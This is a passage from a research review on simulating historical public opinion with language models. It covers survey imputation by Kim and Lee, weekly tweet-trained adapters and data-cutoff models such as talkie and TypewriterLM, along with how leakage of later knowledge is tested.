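All these tests for leakage look for something that nobody at the target date could have known, such as the name of a disease or the winner of a close election. One such detail is enough to prove event leakage, but no single answer can prove attitude leakage. Some office clerks in 1970 surely did object to a colleague's smoking, so one simulated clerk who objects doesn't prove leakage. The share of simulated clerks who object may still be wrong, but showing that would require a survey from about 1970.

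The restrictions mostly concern events. Wu and colleagues forbid "events or developments" from after the survey date, and Gao and colleagues use similar terms. A researcher could add values and norms to the list, but the model would then have to separate the later norms from everything else it has learned. The essay *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes what would need erasing as "not a single fact but a whole social context". A model that ignores the pandemic can use the four-year cycle to get the right answer about the Tokyo Olympics, but it has no comparable rule for working out the share of clerks who minded the smoke.

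None of the experiments with date restrictions measured whether telling a model to ignore later attitudes has any effect beyond that of giving it the year. Saha and colleagues measured the effect of the year alone and found it small. A direct test would use survey questions on which opinion changed gradually, without any one event to explain the change. Researchers would have the same model estimate the answers to an old survey twice, once given only the year and once also told to ignore everything later, and compare both estimates with the real distribution of answers.

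## Models fitted to dated surveys and dated posts

A date restriction is an instruction to a model to leave out what it learned from later text. The alternative is to train the model on evidence from the target date, such as answers to other survey questions from the same year or posts from the same week.

Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, fitted language models to the General Social Survey to predict how Americans would have answered questions in years when the survey didn't include them. The survey can't repeat every question in every round. In their training data, 60 per cent of the questions appeared in only one year and another 17 per cent in two.

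### How the model combines question, person and year

The data contain the answers of 68,846 people to 3,699 questions in 33 survey rounds between 1972 and 2021. Kim and Lee reduced every answer to one of two sides, so "strongly agree" and "agree" both count as agreement. The model represents the question, the respondent and the year each as a list of 50 numbers.

Alpaca-7B, a small open language model, processes the wording of the question, and a trainable layer compresses its output to 50 numbers. Training leaves the language model's weights unchanged. The lists of numbers for the respondent and the year start out random, and training adjusts them until people with similar answers have similar lists, as do years with similar patterns of answers.

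The three lists together form $x_0$, which passes through three "cross layers":

$$x_{l+1}=x_0\odot(W_l x_l+b_l)+x_l$$

Here $W_l$ and $b_l$ are learned weights, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The multiplication lets the effect of one input depend on another. For example, being conservative may matter more for a question about compulsory vaccination during a pandemic than before it. After three ordinary layers, the model outputs the probability that this person would agree with this question in this year. To estimate public opinion, Kim and Lee average the probabilities over everyone interviewed that year, using the survey's weights, and correct a small bias that the averaging introduces.

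The language model only turns each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It isn't given the year or anything about the respondent, so the list is the same for 1974 as for 2018, and the information about dates has to come from the survey. To predict support for same-sex marriage in 1990, the full model uses the real respondents from 1990 and what it has learned from their answers on other subjects.

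### Predicting hidden answers

Kim and Lee trained the model on about nine-tenths of the data and tested it on the rest. They measured how well it predicted individuals' answers by AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen "agree" answer than to a randomly chosen "disagree" answer. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

| What the model has to predict | AUC, individuals | Correlation, public opinion | Public opinion within 5 points |
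|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered answers | 0.868 | above 0.98 | 91.9% |
| All answers to a question in one year | 0.862 | above 0.98 | 73.6% |
| All answers to a question in every year | 0.701 | 0.68 | 17.5% |

The first version of the paper reported an AUC of 0.86 and a correlation of 0.98 for missing years, and the latest version reports the same figures. Other passages in the latest version give an AUC of 0.857 or 0.829 for what appears to be the same task. Even the lowest AUC is well above the 0.727 for MICE, a standard statistical method that fills each gap using the person's other answers.

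The correlation of 0.98 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers many questions at once. Almost everyone agrees with some statements and almost nobody with others, and a model gets credit for knowing which is which. Suppose that agreement varies between questions with a standard deviation of 25 points, and that each question's results vary around their own average over the years with a standard deviation of 5. A model that predicted each question's average in every year would then achieve a correlation of

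$$\frac{25}{\sqrt{25^2+5^2}}\approx 0.98$$

without predicting any change at all.

The average error, which was 3.8 points for missing years, is more informative. With only two answer options, the normalized Wasserstein distance is the difference in either option's share, so this error equals a distance of 0.038, slightly more than the largest shift that Saha and colleagues counted as stable. The method can therefore detect a large change in opinion but could easily miss a small one or show one that did not happen.

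Kim and Lee also fitted a trend line to each question's results, without a language model. The table gives the rank correlation and the average error in points for their model and for the best type of trend line.

| Missing years | Model | Best trend line |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.982 / 3.8 | 0.984 / 3.0 |
| Question known from two other years | 0.965 / 4.7 | 0.948 / 5.5 |
| Nearest known year at least three years away | 0.971 / 4.7 | 0.958 / 5.4 |
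| Opinion unusually volatile | 0.960 / 4.5 | 0.958 / 4.4 |

Over all missing years, the trend line had a smaller error than the model. The model did better, by less than a point, on questions where the known years were few or distant. For questions with data from only one other year, the model's average error was 5.1 points. Kim and Lee treat the trend lines as inapplicable to these questions, though repeating the one known figure would be a natural comparison.

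The model seems to make little use of its list of numbers for the year. When Kim and Lee shuffled these lists, the AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.849, whereas shuffling the respondents' lists reduced it to 0.720. But each round of the survey has a new sample, so a respondent's list also carries information about the year. The shuffling therefore can't show how much the date matters, though it does suggest that the model's predictions depend heavily on the other answers people gave that year.

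### Polls from the missing years

Predicting a survey year that was hidden from the model only approximates predicting a year the survey never covered. Kim and Lee therefore compared their predictions with polls by Gallup, Pew, CBS and other organizations in the Roper Center's archive. They looked for questions with similar wording and had Gemini 2.5 Pro check each match.

In 624 cases where the General Social Survey had not asked a poll's question that year, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the polls and an average error of 12.0 points. In 579 cases where the survey had asked the same question, its own results were only slightly closer to the polls, with a correlation of 0.82 and an average difference of 11.2 points. Kim and Lee treat the survey's own agreement with the polls as the upper limit for any model trained on it.

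With a ceiling that low, the comparison is so noisy that a model tracking changes in opinion would be hard to tell from one repeating the nearest known result. Two good surveys that asked the same public the same question in the same year should rarely differ by 11 points, so many of the matched questions probably weren't equivalent. Gemini matched them only on whether a "yes" to one would generally imply a "yes" to the other.

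The same-sex marriage example is better evidence. The model had results for this question only from 2006 to 2018, but its predictions closely followed the gradual rise in support that 16 other polls recorded between 1992 and 2015. This suggests that it can extend a trend to years before the question was first asked in its data. However, it also drew on a nearly identical question and several others about same-sex relations, and the polls start too late to check its predictions for 1972 to 1991.

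Another example is the busing of Black and white children to schools in other districts. The survey has not included a question about it since 1996, but the model's prediction for 2019 was close to a Gallup result from 2019. The model predicted little change since the 1990s, so repeating the last known figure might have been as accurate.

Kim and Lee tested whether closely related questions reveal the answer. Removing the 50 questions most correlated with the target barely lowered the AUC. When they hid whole groups of questions that the survey asks together, the correlation for public opinion fell to 0.937 and the average error rose to 5.3 points. The predictions were still fairly accurate, and this test is more realistic because surveys tend to add and drop questions in groups.

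### Filling a gap and dating an opinion

About two-thirds of the predictions for missing years were interpolations, meaning that the survey had asked the same question both earlier and later. If the share who agreed was $p(t_1)$ in the earlier year and $p(t_2)$ in the later one, a straight line gives the estimate for a year $t$ between them:

$$\hat p(t)=p(t_1)+\frac{t-t_1}{t_2-t_1}\,\bigl[p(t_2)-p(t_1)\bigr]$$

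If support was 40 per cent in 2010 and 46 per cent in 2014, a straight line between them gives 43 per cent for 2012. If a model also predicts 43, that is very weak evidence that it can reproduce past opinion, because the line would be far off only if opinion had swung away and back within four years. More than three-quarters of the hidden answers came from a year within three years of a year in the training data, so most of the gaps were short.

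The average error was 3.4 points for years between known results, 4.6 for years before the first and 4.9 for years after the last. The model had trained on other answers from those later years, so predicting them isn't forecasting in the usual sense, where no answers from the target year exist yet. Training on other answers from the same year may also explain why accuracy fell so little with distance. The rank correlations were still 0.96 or 0.97 at eight or more years from the nearest known result.

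The results are much weaker on questions the survey never asked, where a model that could date opinion without such anchors should do well. Only 34.3 per cent of predictions were within 10 points of the real share. If the real shares were spread evenly from 0 to 100, always answering "50 per cent" would come that close 20 per cent of the time. The correlation of 0.68 again mixes differences between questions with changes over time, so it doesn't show whether the model predicts even the direction of change.

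This test also allows anchors of a kind, because the training data include other questions from every year, many on related subjects. Kim and Lee warn that the result may not hold for topics the survey has never covered. Training on the survey gave no clear advantage here either. On the 2018 data, GPT-4o was right 70.3 per cent of the time when prompted with ten of a person's other answers, compared with 67.2 per cent for Kim and Lee's model.

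### Could later text raise the scores?

Kim and Lee argue that their model didn't rely on leaked survey answers. The training text of their language models ended by September 2021, so it could not have included individual answers from the 2021 survey. Predictions for missing questions were still about as good for 2021 as for other years, which is reasonable evidence against memorized answers. It doesn't show how later text affected predictions for earlier years such as 1975 or 1990, for which the language models had decades of later writing to learn from.

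That writing could affect only the question's list of numbers. A language model trained after attitudes to same-sex marriage had changed might represent a question about it as similar to others on which opinion became more liberal. The rest of the model could then apply those questions' trend to this one, which would be a form of attitude leakage.

Later knowledge in the language model probably helps little in predicting missing years. Alpaca-7B, GPT-J-6B and the much smaller RoBERTa-large had AUCs of 0.862, 0.861 and 0.854, so whatever the larger models had learned from text added little. For questions never asked, the AUCs were 0.701, 0.661 and 0.573. The choice of language model matters far more there, so later knowledge could help more. Using models trained only on text from before the target date would remove this possibility.

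### Later attempts to fit models to surveys

Later work supports training on survey data in general. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models on 3,362 survey questions and reduced the gap between predicted and real answers by up to 46 per cent compared with other methods. Predictions also improved for surveys outside the training data, but such surveys can come from years that the training data covers, so this isn't evidence about other dates.

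Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, object that Kim and Lee measured how accurately the model predicted individual answers but did not evaluate distributions or uncertainty. The first objection is a little harsh, since Kim and Lee did compare predicted and real shares of the public. The second matters more, because a historian who uses a predicted figure for 1985 needs to know how wrong it could be. Kim and Lee themselves found that their model understated how much people in the same demographic group differ.

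In their own experiment, Holtdirk and colleagues deleted half the answers to a question, showed a language model up to 100 similar respondents and asked it for the probability of each possible answer. They then checked how often the resulting 95 per cent confidence interval contained the true relationship between the opinion and political ideology. When the deletions were random, the best model's intervals contained it 91 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for MICE. The model was also less consistent across topics, with a low of 76 per cent, compared with a low of 86 per cent for MICE.

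Two of the surveys used by Holtdirk and colleagues bear on leakage. The best model reached 78 per cent on both the 2021 and the 2025 German election surveys, although its training text ended before the second. Training on text from the earlier period therefore gave it no visible advantage, though two surveys are too few to settle the matter. Unlike Kim and Lee, who removed a whole year's answers, Holtdirk and colleagues removed some people's answers within a survey. Their experiment weakens the case for using language models to fill ordinary gaps but doesn't test the claim about missing years.

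### Weekly models trained on tweets

Posts can supply dated evidence where no survey exists. In *Extracting Affect Aggregates from Longitudinal Social Media Data with Temporal Adapters*, Ahnert, Pellert and colleagues (2024) used 13.6 million tweets by 21,576 British users from November 2019 to June 2020. They trained a separate adapter, which is a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model, on each of the 35 weeks of tweets. The model was Llama 3 8B. They trained the adapters only to predict the next word in that week's tweets and used no survey results in training.

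To get an answer for a given week, the researchers switched on that week's adapter and gave the model a question from the polling company YouGov about people's mood over the past week. They added "I felt" and one of the possible answers, such as "scared", and calculated the answer's probability:

$$P_w(a\mid q)=\prod_i p_{\theta+\Delta_w}(a_i\mid q,a_{<i})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the frozen weights, $\Delta_w$ for the adapter of week $w$, and $a_i$ for the successive pieces of the answer. The paper compares the changes in this probability with YouGov's weekly survey of about 2,000 British adults.

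The correlations were strongly positive for the emotions scared, sad, happy, frustrated, bored and energetic. Fear, for example, peaked in both series around the announcement of the first lockdown on 23 March 2020. Optimism had a strongly negative correlation, and the remaining emotions had weak ones. After both series were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the root mean square error ranged from 0.20 for boredom and frustration to 0.60 for optimism.

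The failure on optimism probably comes from the tweets, because a conventional program that classifies the emotion of each tweet also produced a negative correlation. Both methods also showed a second rise in fear around the beginning of June that did not appear in the survey. The emotions people express on Twitter can evidently change differently from those a representative sample reports.

The same adapters also answered three questions about politics. Their answers on disapproval of the government had a strong positive correlation with the survey results. The correlations were moderate for the future of the National Health Service and for Boris Johnson's performance as prime minister, but YouGov had only nine monthly results for each. With nine results, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant.

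The results were fairly robust to wording. A different questionnaire that measures each emotion through several adjectives gave similar correlations for "scared" and "sad". This is compatible with the large wording effects that Saha and colleagues found, because a new wording that raised every week's answer by the same amount would leave the correlation unchanged. Adding "I felt" before the answer made the results more consistent.

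Because the comparison rescales each series to its own range, it shows when the public was most frightened but not what share of people were frightened. Ahnert and colleagues acknowledge that the relative probabilities of different answers depend on the model's original training. They also considered agreement with the surveys when they chose how long and how fast to train the adapters, which probably makes the correlations somewhat too favourable. The 35 weeks also contain one enormous event, and a method that tracks rising fear as a lockdown begins may not track a slow change in attitudes over ten years.

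Later knowledge can't produce the changes by itself, because all 35 adapters share the same frozen weights and the prompt names no date. It could still amplify them. Llama 3 appeared in 2024, so its original training text probably included later accounts of how frightened people had been in March 2020. An adapter trained on tweets about lockdown could make the model draw on those accounts. In a separate experiment, the probability of "happy" rose almost in a straight line with the share of happy tweets in the training data. This confirms that the tweets affect the answers but doesn't rule out that later knowledge does too.

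*Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports that simulated users based on another small model, Mistral-7B, followed average opinion in social-network data about COVID-19 and an election. The simulation was compared only with opinion on the networks themselves, so, as with the tweets, the result doesn't show that it follows the wider public. Adapters need no survey for training and could be asked about subjects that no pollster covered. But it took a comparison with YouGov's results to show that the estimates for fear were good and those for optimism moved in the wrong direction.

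## Models trained only on text from before a date

The language model in Kim and Lee's system was trained on text written decades after many of the surveys it helped to fill in. A data-cutoff model avoids this because it is trained only on text from before a chosen date. Its weights are the $\theta_t$ that a date restriction tries to imitate with a prompt. A model whose training text stops in 1913 has no knowledge of the First World War to ignore, and it has not learned any attitudes that people first put into writing after 1913. In principle, this removes attitude leakage as well as event leakage.

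In *History LLMs*, the economic historians Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue that no prompt can fully remove hindsight from an ordinary language model, which is their reason for training models only on older text. They compare the ordinary model to a historian of the Munich Agreement of 1938, who cannot forget the war that followed. However, far less text survives from before 1913 than people now put on the web in a few years, and a model trained on less text is less capable.

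### A proposal and a first comparison

In *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools*, a 2024 opinion piece in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Varnum, Baumard and colleagues proposed using such models to study the minds of past populations. Psychologists could give a model trained on a population's writing the questionnaires they can no longer give to its members. The proposal calls these simulated respondents "faux individuals", as quoted in Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s*, and their answers could in principle reflect the psychology of past societies.

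Training a model from scratch is expensive, so the literary scholar Ted Underwood and two colleagues first tested whether cheaper methods were good enough. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, they had several models continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. They prompted GPT-4o with the date and either one or twenty examples of period prose, and they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini (trained it further) on about 2,000 period passages. They also tested GPT-1914, a small model with 774 million parameters, trained only on books from 1880 to 1914.

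Another program, trained to estimate when a text was published, dated the continuations. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these estimated dates and those of real passages, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical. The last two columns come from a separate test with expert readers, in which the models answered questions on subjects that people understood differently in 1914, such as the cause of beriberi.

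| Text | Divergence in estimated dates | Readers found it plausible for 1914 | Readers picked it as the real passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one example | 0.310 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, twenty examples | 0.350 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, answering questions | – | 64% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini, answering questions | – | 48% | 4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.002 | 80% | 30% |
| GPT-1914 | 0.006 | – | – |
| Real passages | 0 | – | 56% |

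Prompting clearly failed to make the model imitate period writing, and more examples didn't help. The automated judge could not distinguish the fine-tuned model's answers from real passages, but human readers often could. When shown the real passage beside three model answers, they picked it more than half the time, compared with the quarter expected from guessing. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens tentatively conclude that reliable simulation may require training on period text from the start.

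Their experiment supports only part of that conclusion. The readers never saw GPT-1914's output, which was less coherent than GPT-4o's, so the case for preferring it to fine-tuning rests on the argument that it learned from no later text. The readers also struggled to say what was anachronistic. When they rated answers one at a time, they agreed 79 per cent of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. They found it hard, for example, to decide how ethnocentric an answer had to be to suit 1914, and anyone judging a simulated opinion from that year would have the same difficulty.

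### Three larger models

Since then, several teams have trained much larger data-cutoff models.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| talkie | End of 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens, in English |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens, in English, from 1700 onwards |

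Göttlich and colleagues at the University of Zurich built Ranke-4B as a family of models with different cutoffs, so that researchers could compare, for example, 1929 with 1933. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, chose a cutoff at the end of 1930 because works up to that date are out of copyright in the United States. They also trained a "modern twin" on web pages, with the same design and amount of computation, so any difference between the two must come from the text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM, described in *A Language Model from 1913*, and took nearly 98 per cent of its text from books in Harvard's libraries.

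Old text is also poor in quality because software transcribed it from scanned pages. Levine and colleagues found that training on conventional machine transcriptions was only 30 per cent as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. Newer transcription software makes fewer mistakes, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into the old text.

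Luo and colleagues measured the loss of ability with two standard tests on which guessing scores about 25 per cent. ARC-Easy has school science questions, and HellaSwag involves choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. The last column shows scores on HellaSwag questions about timeless subjects, such as cooking, rewritten in old-fashioned prose.

| Model | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | HellaSwag in old prose |
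|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 43.3% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| talkie | 55.8% | 49.8% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL (2019, 1.55 billion parameters) | 50.8% | 48.8% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B (2025, 4 billion parameters) | 77.4% | 65.9% | 54.0% |

On the ordinary tests, talkie performs about as well as a 2019 model an eighth of its size. Much of the gap between talkie and Qwen3-4B comes from the language of the questions, since the gap nearly disappears in old prose. A researcher who asks a 1913 model a World Values Survey question in the survey's original wording will therefore get an answer that partly reflects the model's unfamiliarity with the phrasing.

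### Checking for later knowledge

Makers of these models test for event leakage in two ways. The simpler is to measure how much a description of an event surprises the model. If the model assigns probability $P_\theta(x)$ to a description $x$ that is $n$ bytes long, its surprise in bits per byte is

$$\text{BPB}=\frac{-\ln P_\theta(x)}{n\,\ln 2}$$

A model's surprise should be higher for events after its training cutoff. When talkie was tested on nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature, its surprise rose after the cutoff, most steeply for events in the 1950s and 1960s. Luo and colleagues tested TypewriterLM on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of 1700 to 2025. Its average surprise rose from 1.24 bits per byte before its cutoff to 1.60 after it, while a modern model's stayed fairly flat over the same years.

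This test shows when most of the training text was written, but it is weak evidence about leaks of later text. The best evidence comes from Lüshi-1840, a classical Chinese model described by Liu (2026). Liu measured the model's surprise at a court history covering 1645 to 1911 and divided it by a modern model's surprise at the same text. This ratio was 38 per cent higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. But it also rose by 9 per cent for an older model whose training collection contained the court history itself. Liu knew from separate checks that some later material remained in Lüshi-1840's training text, and none of the tests on the model revealed it.

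The second method is to ask about events directly. Luo and colleagues described 1,744 events and asked each model what it knew about them and when they happened. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, graded the answers. The strict standard required the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question, while the relaxed standard required only the same kind of detail. The table uses the relaxed standard, and its last column divides the share of later events that a model recalled by the share of earlier ones.

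| Model | Recalled, before cutoff | Recalled, after cutoff | After as a share of before |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base model | 8.8% | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| talkie, post-trained | 53.3% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| TypewriterLM, base model | 6.1% | 0.4% | 6.6% |
| TypewriterLM, larger post-training set | 20.3% | 0.6% | 3.0% |

The last column matters because a model that recalls hardly anything will show few leaks even if its training data contain later text. If later text were as common in the data as earlier text, the share would be near 100 per cent. The shares are lower, so the data are mostly clean. The exact shares are uncertain because each rests on fewer than ten later events and the relaxed standard also counts lucky guesses.

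Leaks can be harmful even when their rate is low. Under the strict standard, talkie recalled none of the later events, yet Levine and colleagues report that it has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. A talkie model also correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936. In their article on Ranke-4B, Göttlich and colleagues state that models with a fixed cutoff reproduce the beliefs and moral judgements of a period more reliably. They give no figures for this, but say they will describe how they validate the models.

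### Can these models speak from a specific year?

A model with no later knowledge is useful only if it also represents the target date well. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies a context, such as a religious magazine published in New York in 1903. In 359 questions, the model fills in a missing phrase or sentence. In 273, it writes a short passage or a line of dialogue, and the other 234 test knowledge and reasoning. The model should decline some of those 234 because they can't be answered from the period's knowledge, such as one about an antenna not yet invented in 1924.

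For open models, the benchmark uses the probability that the model assigns to the real historical answer and to several wrong or anachronistic ones. The Brier score is the average squared error of these probabilities, so lower is better. The other columns show how often the model gave the real answer the highest probability.

| Model | Brier score | Missing text | Writing | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
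| talkie, base model | 0.1574 | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| talkie, post-trained | 0.1593 | 37.4% | 23.8% | 25.1% |
| Modern twin of talkie | 0.1627 | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on period text | 0.1601 | 36.2% | 14.9% | 34.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.1628 | 8.6% | 9.5% | 37.0% |

The model trained on past text performs best here, and comparing it with a model that differs only in its training text shows that the training text explains its advantage. Some of that advantage is stylistic, because a modern model assigns a lower probability to a real answer in old phrasing, whatever opinion the answer expresses. Fine-tuning Qwen on 119 period books nearly closed the gap on filling in missing text but not on writing tasks, where social context matters more.

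In the other kind of scoring, models answer freely. Anthropic's Claude models judge the content, with a score of 90 for a typical real passage in the harder questions. A separate program estimates the date of each answer's style. The researchers rank the error in that estimate among the errors for real passages of the same period and length. If a model's prose were indistinguishable from the real thing, its ranks would be spread evenly from 0 to 1. Date fidelity is

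$$f=100\left(1-\frac{\max(0,\,W-W_0)}{0.5-W_0}\right)$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the model's ranks and an even spread, and $W_0$ is the distance that real passages show by chance. The last column gives the average error in years, and a positive number means that the prose sounds too modern.

| Model | Missing text | Writing | Knowledge | Date fidelity | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
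| talkie, post-trained | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 | 12.6 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 | 79.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on period text | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.8 | 60.9 | 98.2 | 76.7 | 14.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 | 94.2 | −1.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 4.0 |

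The strongest modern models therefore beat talkie at writing as if from a given date, although talkie has never seen most of the text that could mislead it. Their lead is very large on content but smaller on date fidelity, where the confidence intervals of talkie and GPT-5.4 overlap. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens found that prompting failed with GPT-4o, but that result no longer holds for style.

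Underwood and colleagues found that modern models still exaggerate whatever differs from present-day norms, for example by making female characters too pious. A simulated survey with the same fault would make the past look more different from the present than it was, which is the opposite of attitude leakage.

A free answer also shows only that a model can produce one suitable response. Estimating a response distribution requires the right probability for every response, and the first kind of scoring comes closer to testing that. Even talkie gave the real answer the highest probability in only a quarter of the writing questions. Underwood and colleagues consider none of the models they tested reliable enough for research that depends on such probabilities.

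### A cutoff is only the latest possible date

A model with a 1913 cutoff has learned from text written up to 1913, most of it much earlier. TypewriterLM's text starts in 1700 and comes mainly from the nineteenth century. If $w_s$ is the share of training text from year $s$, and $P_s$ is the distribution of answers that the writers of that year would give, a prompt with no other clue to the date should produce roughly

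$$P_{\theta_t}(a\mid q)\approx\sum_{s\le t}w_s\,P_s(a\mid q)$$

Suppose the share of writers who favour votes for women rises steadily from 10 per cent in 1813 to 60 per cent in 1913, and the text is spread evenly over the century. The model would estimate support at 35 per cent, the figure for 1863.

TypewriterLM mixes older and newer word meanings. When Luo and colleagues prompted it to define words whose meaning changed with industrialization, its definition of "train" was cars drawn by a locomotive, but its definition of "coach" was a vehicle drawn by two horses. Training text can also include very little from the last years before the cutoff. Lüshi-1840 has a nominal cutoff of 1840, but Liu puts the real end of its coverage nearer 1820, because the court chronicles that dominate its later text stop there.

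A reader's comment, *On what data is it trained?*, raised this objection to Ranke-4B, whose project page invites users to imagine interviewing thousands of educated people from 1913. Ranke-4B is a family of models with different cutoff dates, so researchers can partly address the objection by comparing them. But if each later model also learns from all the earlier text, the difference between models will understate the change in opinion. For example, if text from after 1913 made up a fifth of the 1929 model's data, and opinion moved by 20 points between the two periods, the model's answer would move by only 4 points.

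Setting an earliest date for the training text as well as a latest one, as GPT-1914 does with 1880, would narrow the range of dates but leave less text to train on. Naming a year in the prompt doesn't require discarding any text. It works to some extent for talkie, whose prose was on average 12.6 years too modern for its target. Underwood and colleagues attribute the skew toward later years to the larger number of books from the end of the period. They tested only the style of the answers, so it is unknown whether naming a year shifts talkie's opinions as much as its prose.

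### Who got into print

People who published books before 1913 were richer, better educated and more often male than the general population. Libraries kept some of what was printed and digitized some of what they kept. The proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, are the closest thing to recorded speech of ordinary people in TypewriterLM's training text, and they make up 0.07 per cent of it.

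Göttlich and colleagues, who make such models, accept that they are never neutral reconstructions of the past. SourceForge's *history llms.mirror*, a copy of the Ranke-4B project page, calls the models "aggregate witnesses" to the textual culture of their era, which is a much smaller claim than saying they reproduce public opinion.

In an interview with Scientific American, Varnum suggested fine-tuning the models or weighting their responses to correct the bias, then checking the results against other historical records, though he called this a real challenge. A researcher could apply Argyle and colleagues' weighting method to match the mix of occupations in the 1910 census. That would correct the proportion of farm labourers, but the model's predictions for them would still come mostly from what other people wrote about them, and weighting can't supply the missing letters and diaries. Underwood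 and colleagues likewise say their benchmark can't test a claim to represent people picked at random from the streets of 1850.

### How later attitudes get back in

Luo and colleagues found that later volumes of journals had entered TypewriterLM's training text because library catalogues listed them under the year the journal first appeared. The model correctly dated the founding of Czechoslovakia to 1918, probably from a series of reports on mineral resources that began in 1882. An earlier version could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which they traced to a congressional journal that began in 1789. New editions can also bring in later text, because a book from 1850 may carry an introduction and footnotes from 1950.

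Such errors can ruin a collection that has no reliable dates. In a first attempt at a Chinese model, Liu dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This method assigned the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The collection contained very little from after 1644 except stray material from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Liu then had a language model date the books from their titles and opening characters, and removed paragraphs containing names that indicated a later date. A search for other names still turned up at least four late books and 2,741 notes that an editor added to a medical classic in 1924.

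All three teams filter their training text or promise to, and Levine and colleagues are developing better software to detect documents written after the cutoff date. These filters rely on names, dates and vocabulary. An essay from 1950 on raising children may contain none that reveal when it was written, and it would then add the attitudes of 1950 to the training text.

Modern influence is harder to keep out of post-training, because there are no chatbot conversations from 1930 to train on. Levine and colleagues started with questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate talkie's answers, trained talkie towards the higher-rated ones, and finished by training it on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this inevitably makes talkie's behaviour more modern. After post-training, an earlier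 version wrote in numbered lists like those in web articles. They hope eventually to use their own historical models as judges.

Luo and colleagues were stricter, requiring every word of an answer in most of TypewriterLM's post-training to appear either in a source passage from before 1913 or on a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". This keeps out later vocabulary but doesn't separate common opinions from rare ones. For example, "women are the equals of men" uses no word that was new in 1913. Modern models also helped choose which answers to keep. Luo and colleagues concede that later social values may have leaked into the model and that their tests would have difficulty detecting them.

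Researchers can avoid the problem by using the base model, which has had no post-training, and comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, as Ahnert and colleagues did with their weekly adapters. The *Chronologic* results support this approach, since talkie's base version did better than its post-trained version on every measure of probability.

### Few surveys to check against

Scientific polling of national populations began in the 1930s, after the cutoffs of TypewriterLM and talkie, so no survey can show whether these models' answers match public opinion at their cutoffs. Varnum proposes using other records, which offer a partial check. Göttlich and colleagues mention research that traces religious belief through British wills from 1300 to 1850, and efforts to have historical models forecast elections. But wills and votes record what some people did, and a model could match an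 election result while getting the reasons for it wrong.

Researchers could test models with later cutoffs directly against polls. The 1939 and 1946 versions of Ranke-4B overlap with the first decade of polling. *StoriesLM v2 1950* belongs to a family of 125 small models with successive cutoffs. These models predict a missing word, so they could estimate the probability of "yes" or "no". *Time Machine GPT*, by Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues, applies the same idea to recent years with a series of models, each without knowledge of later facts or language. Luo and colleagues list other families with yearly cutoffs from 2000 to 2024, mainly for financial forecasting.

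The best experiment would be to put the same International Social Survey question to two models from those recent families, one with a 2006 cutoff and one with a 2016 cutoff, and compare the difference between their answers with the change in the real survey. Neither the talkie team nor the TypewriterLM team reports comparing its model with a poll. Even if the recent models matched the change in the survey, that would be weak evidence that a 1913 model reflects the opinion of its time, because far more kinds of people write on the web than published books before the First World War.

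## Frozen models and populations that change

A language model becomes a model of the past once its developer stops updating it. GPT-3.5's training text ends in September 2021, so by September 2026 its cutoff was five years old. Whether such a model can represent the public today depends on how wrong it was about public opinion at its cutoff and how much opinion has changed since.

Let $P$ be the frozen model's answer, $T$ its training cutoff and $t$ a later date. Because the Wasserstein distance obeys the triangle inequality,

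$$W(P,G_t)\;\le\;W(P,G_T)+W(G_T,G_t)$$

A frozen model's error at a later date is at most its error at the training cutoff plus the distance that opinion has moved since then. By the triangle inequality, the later error is also at least the difference between those two distances.

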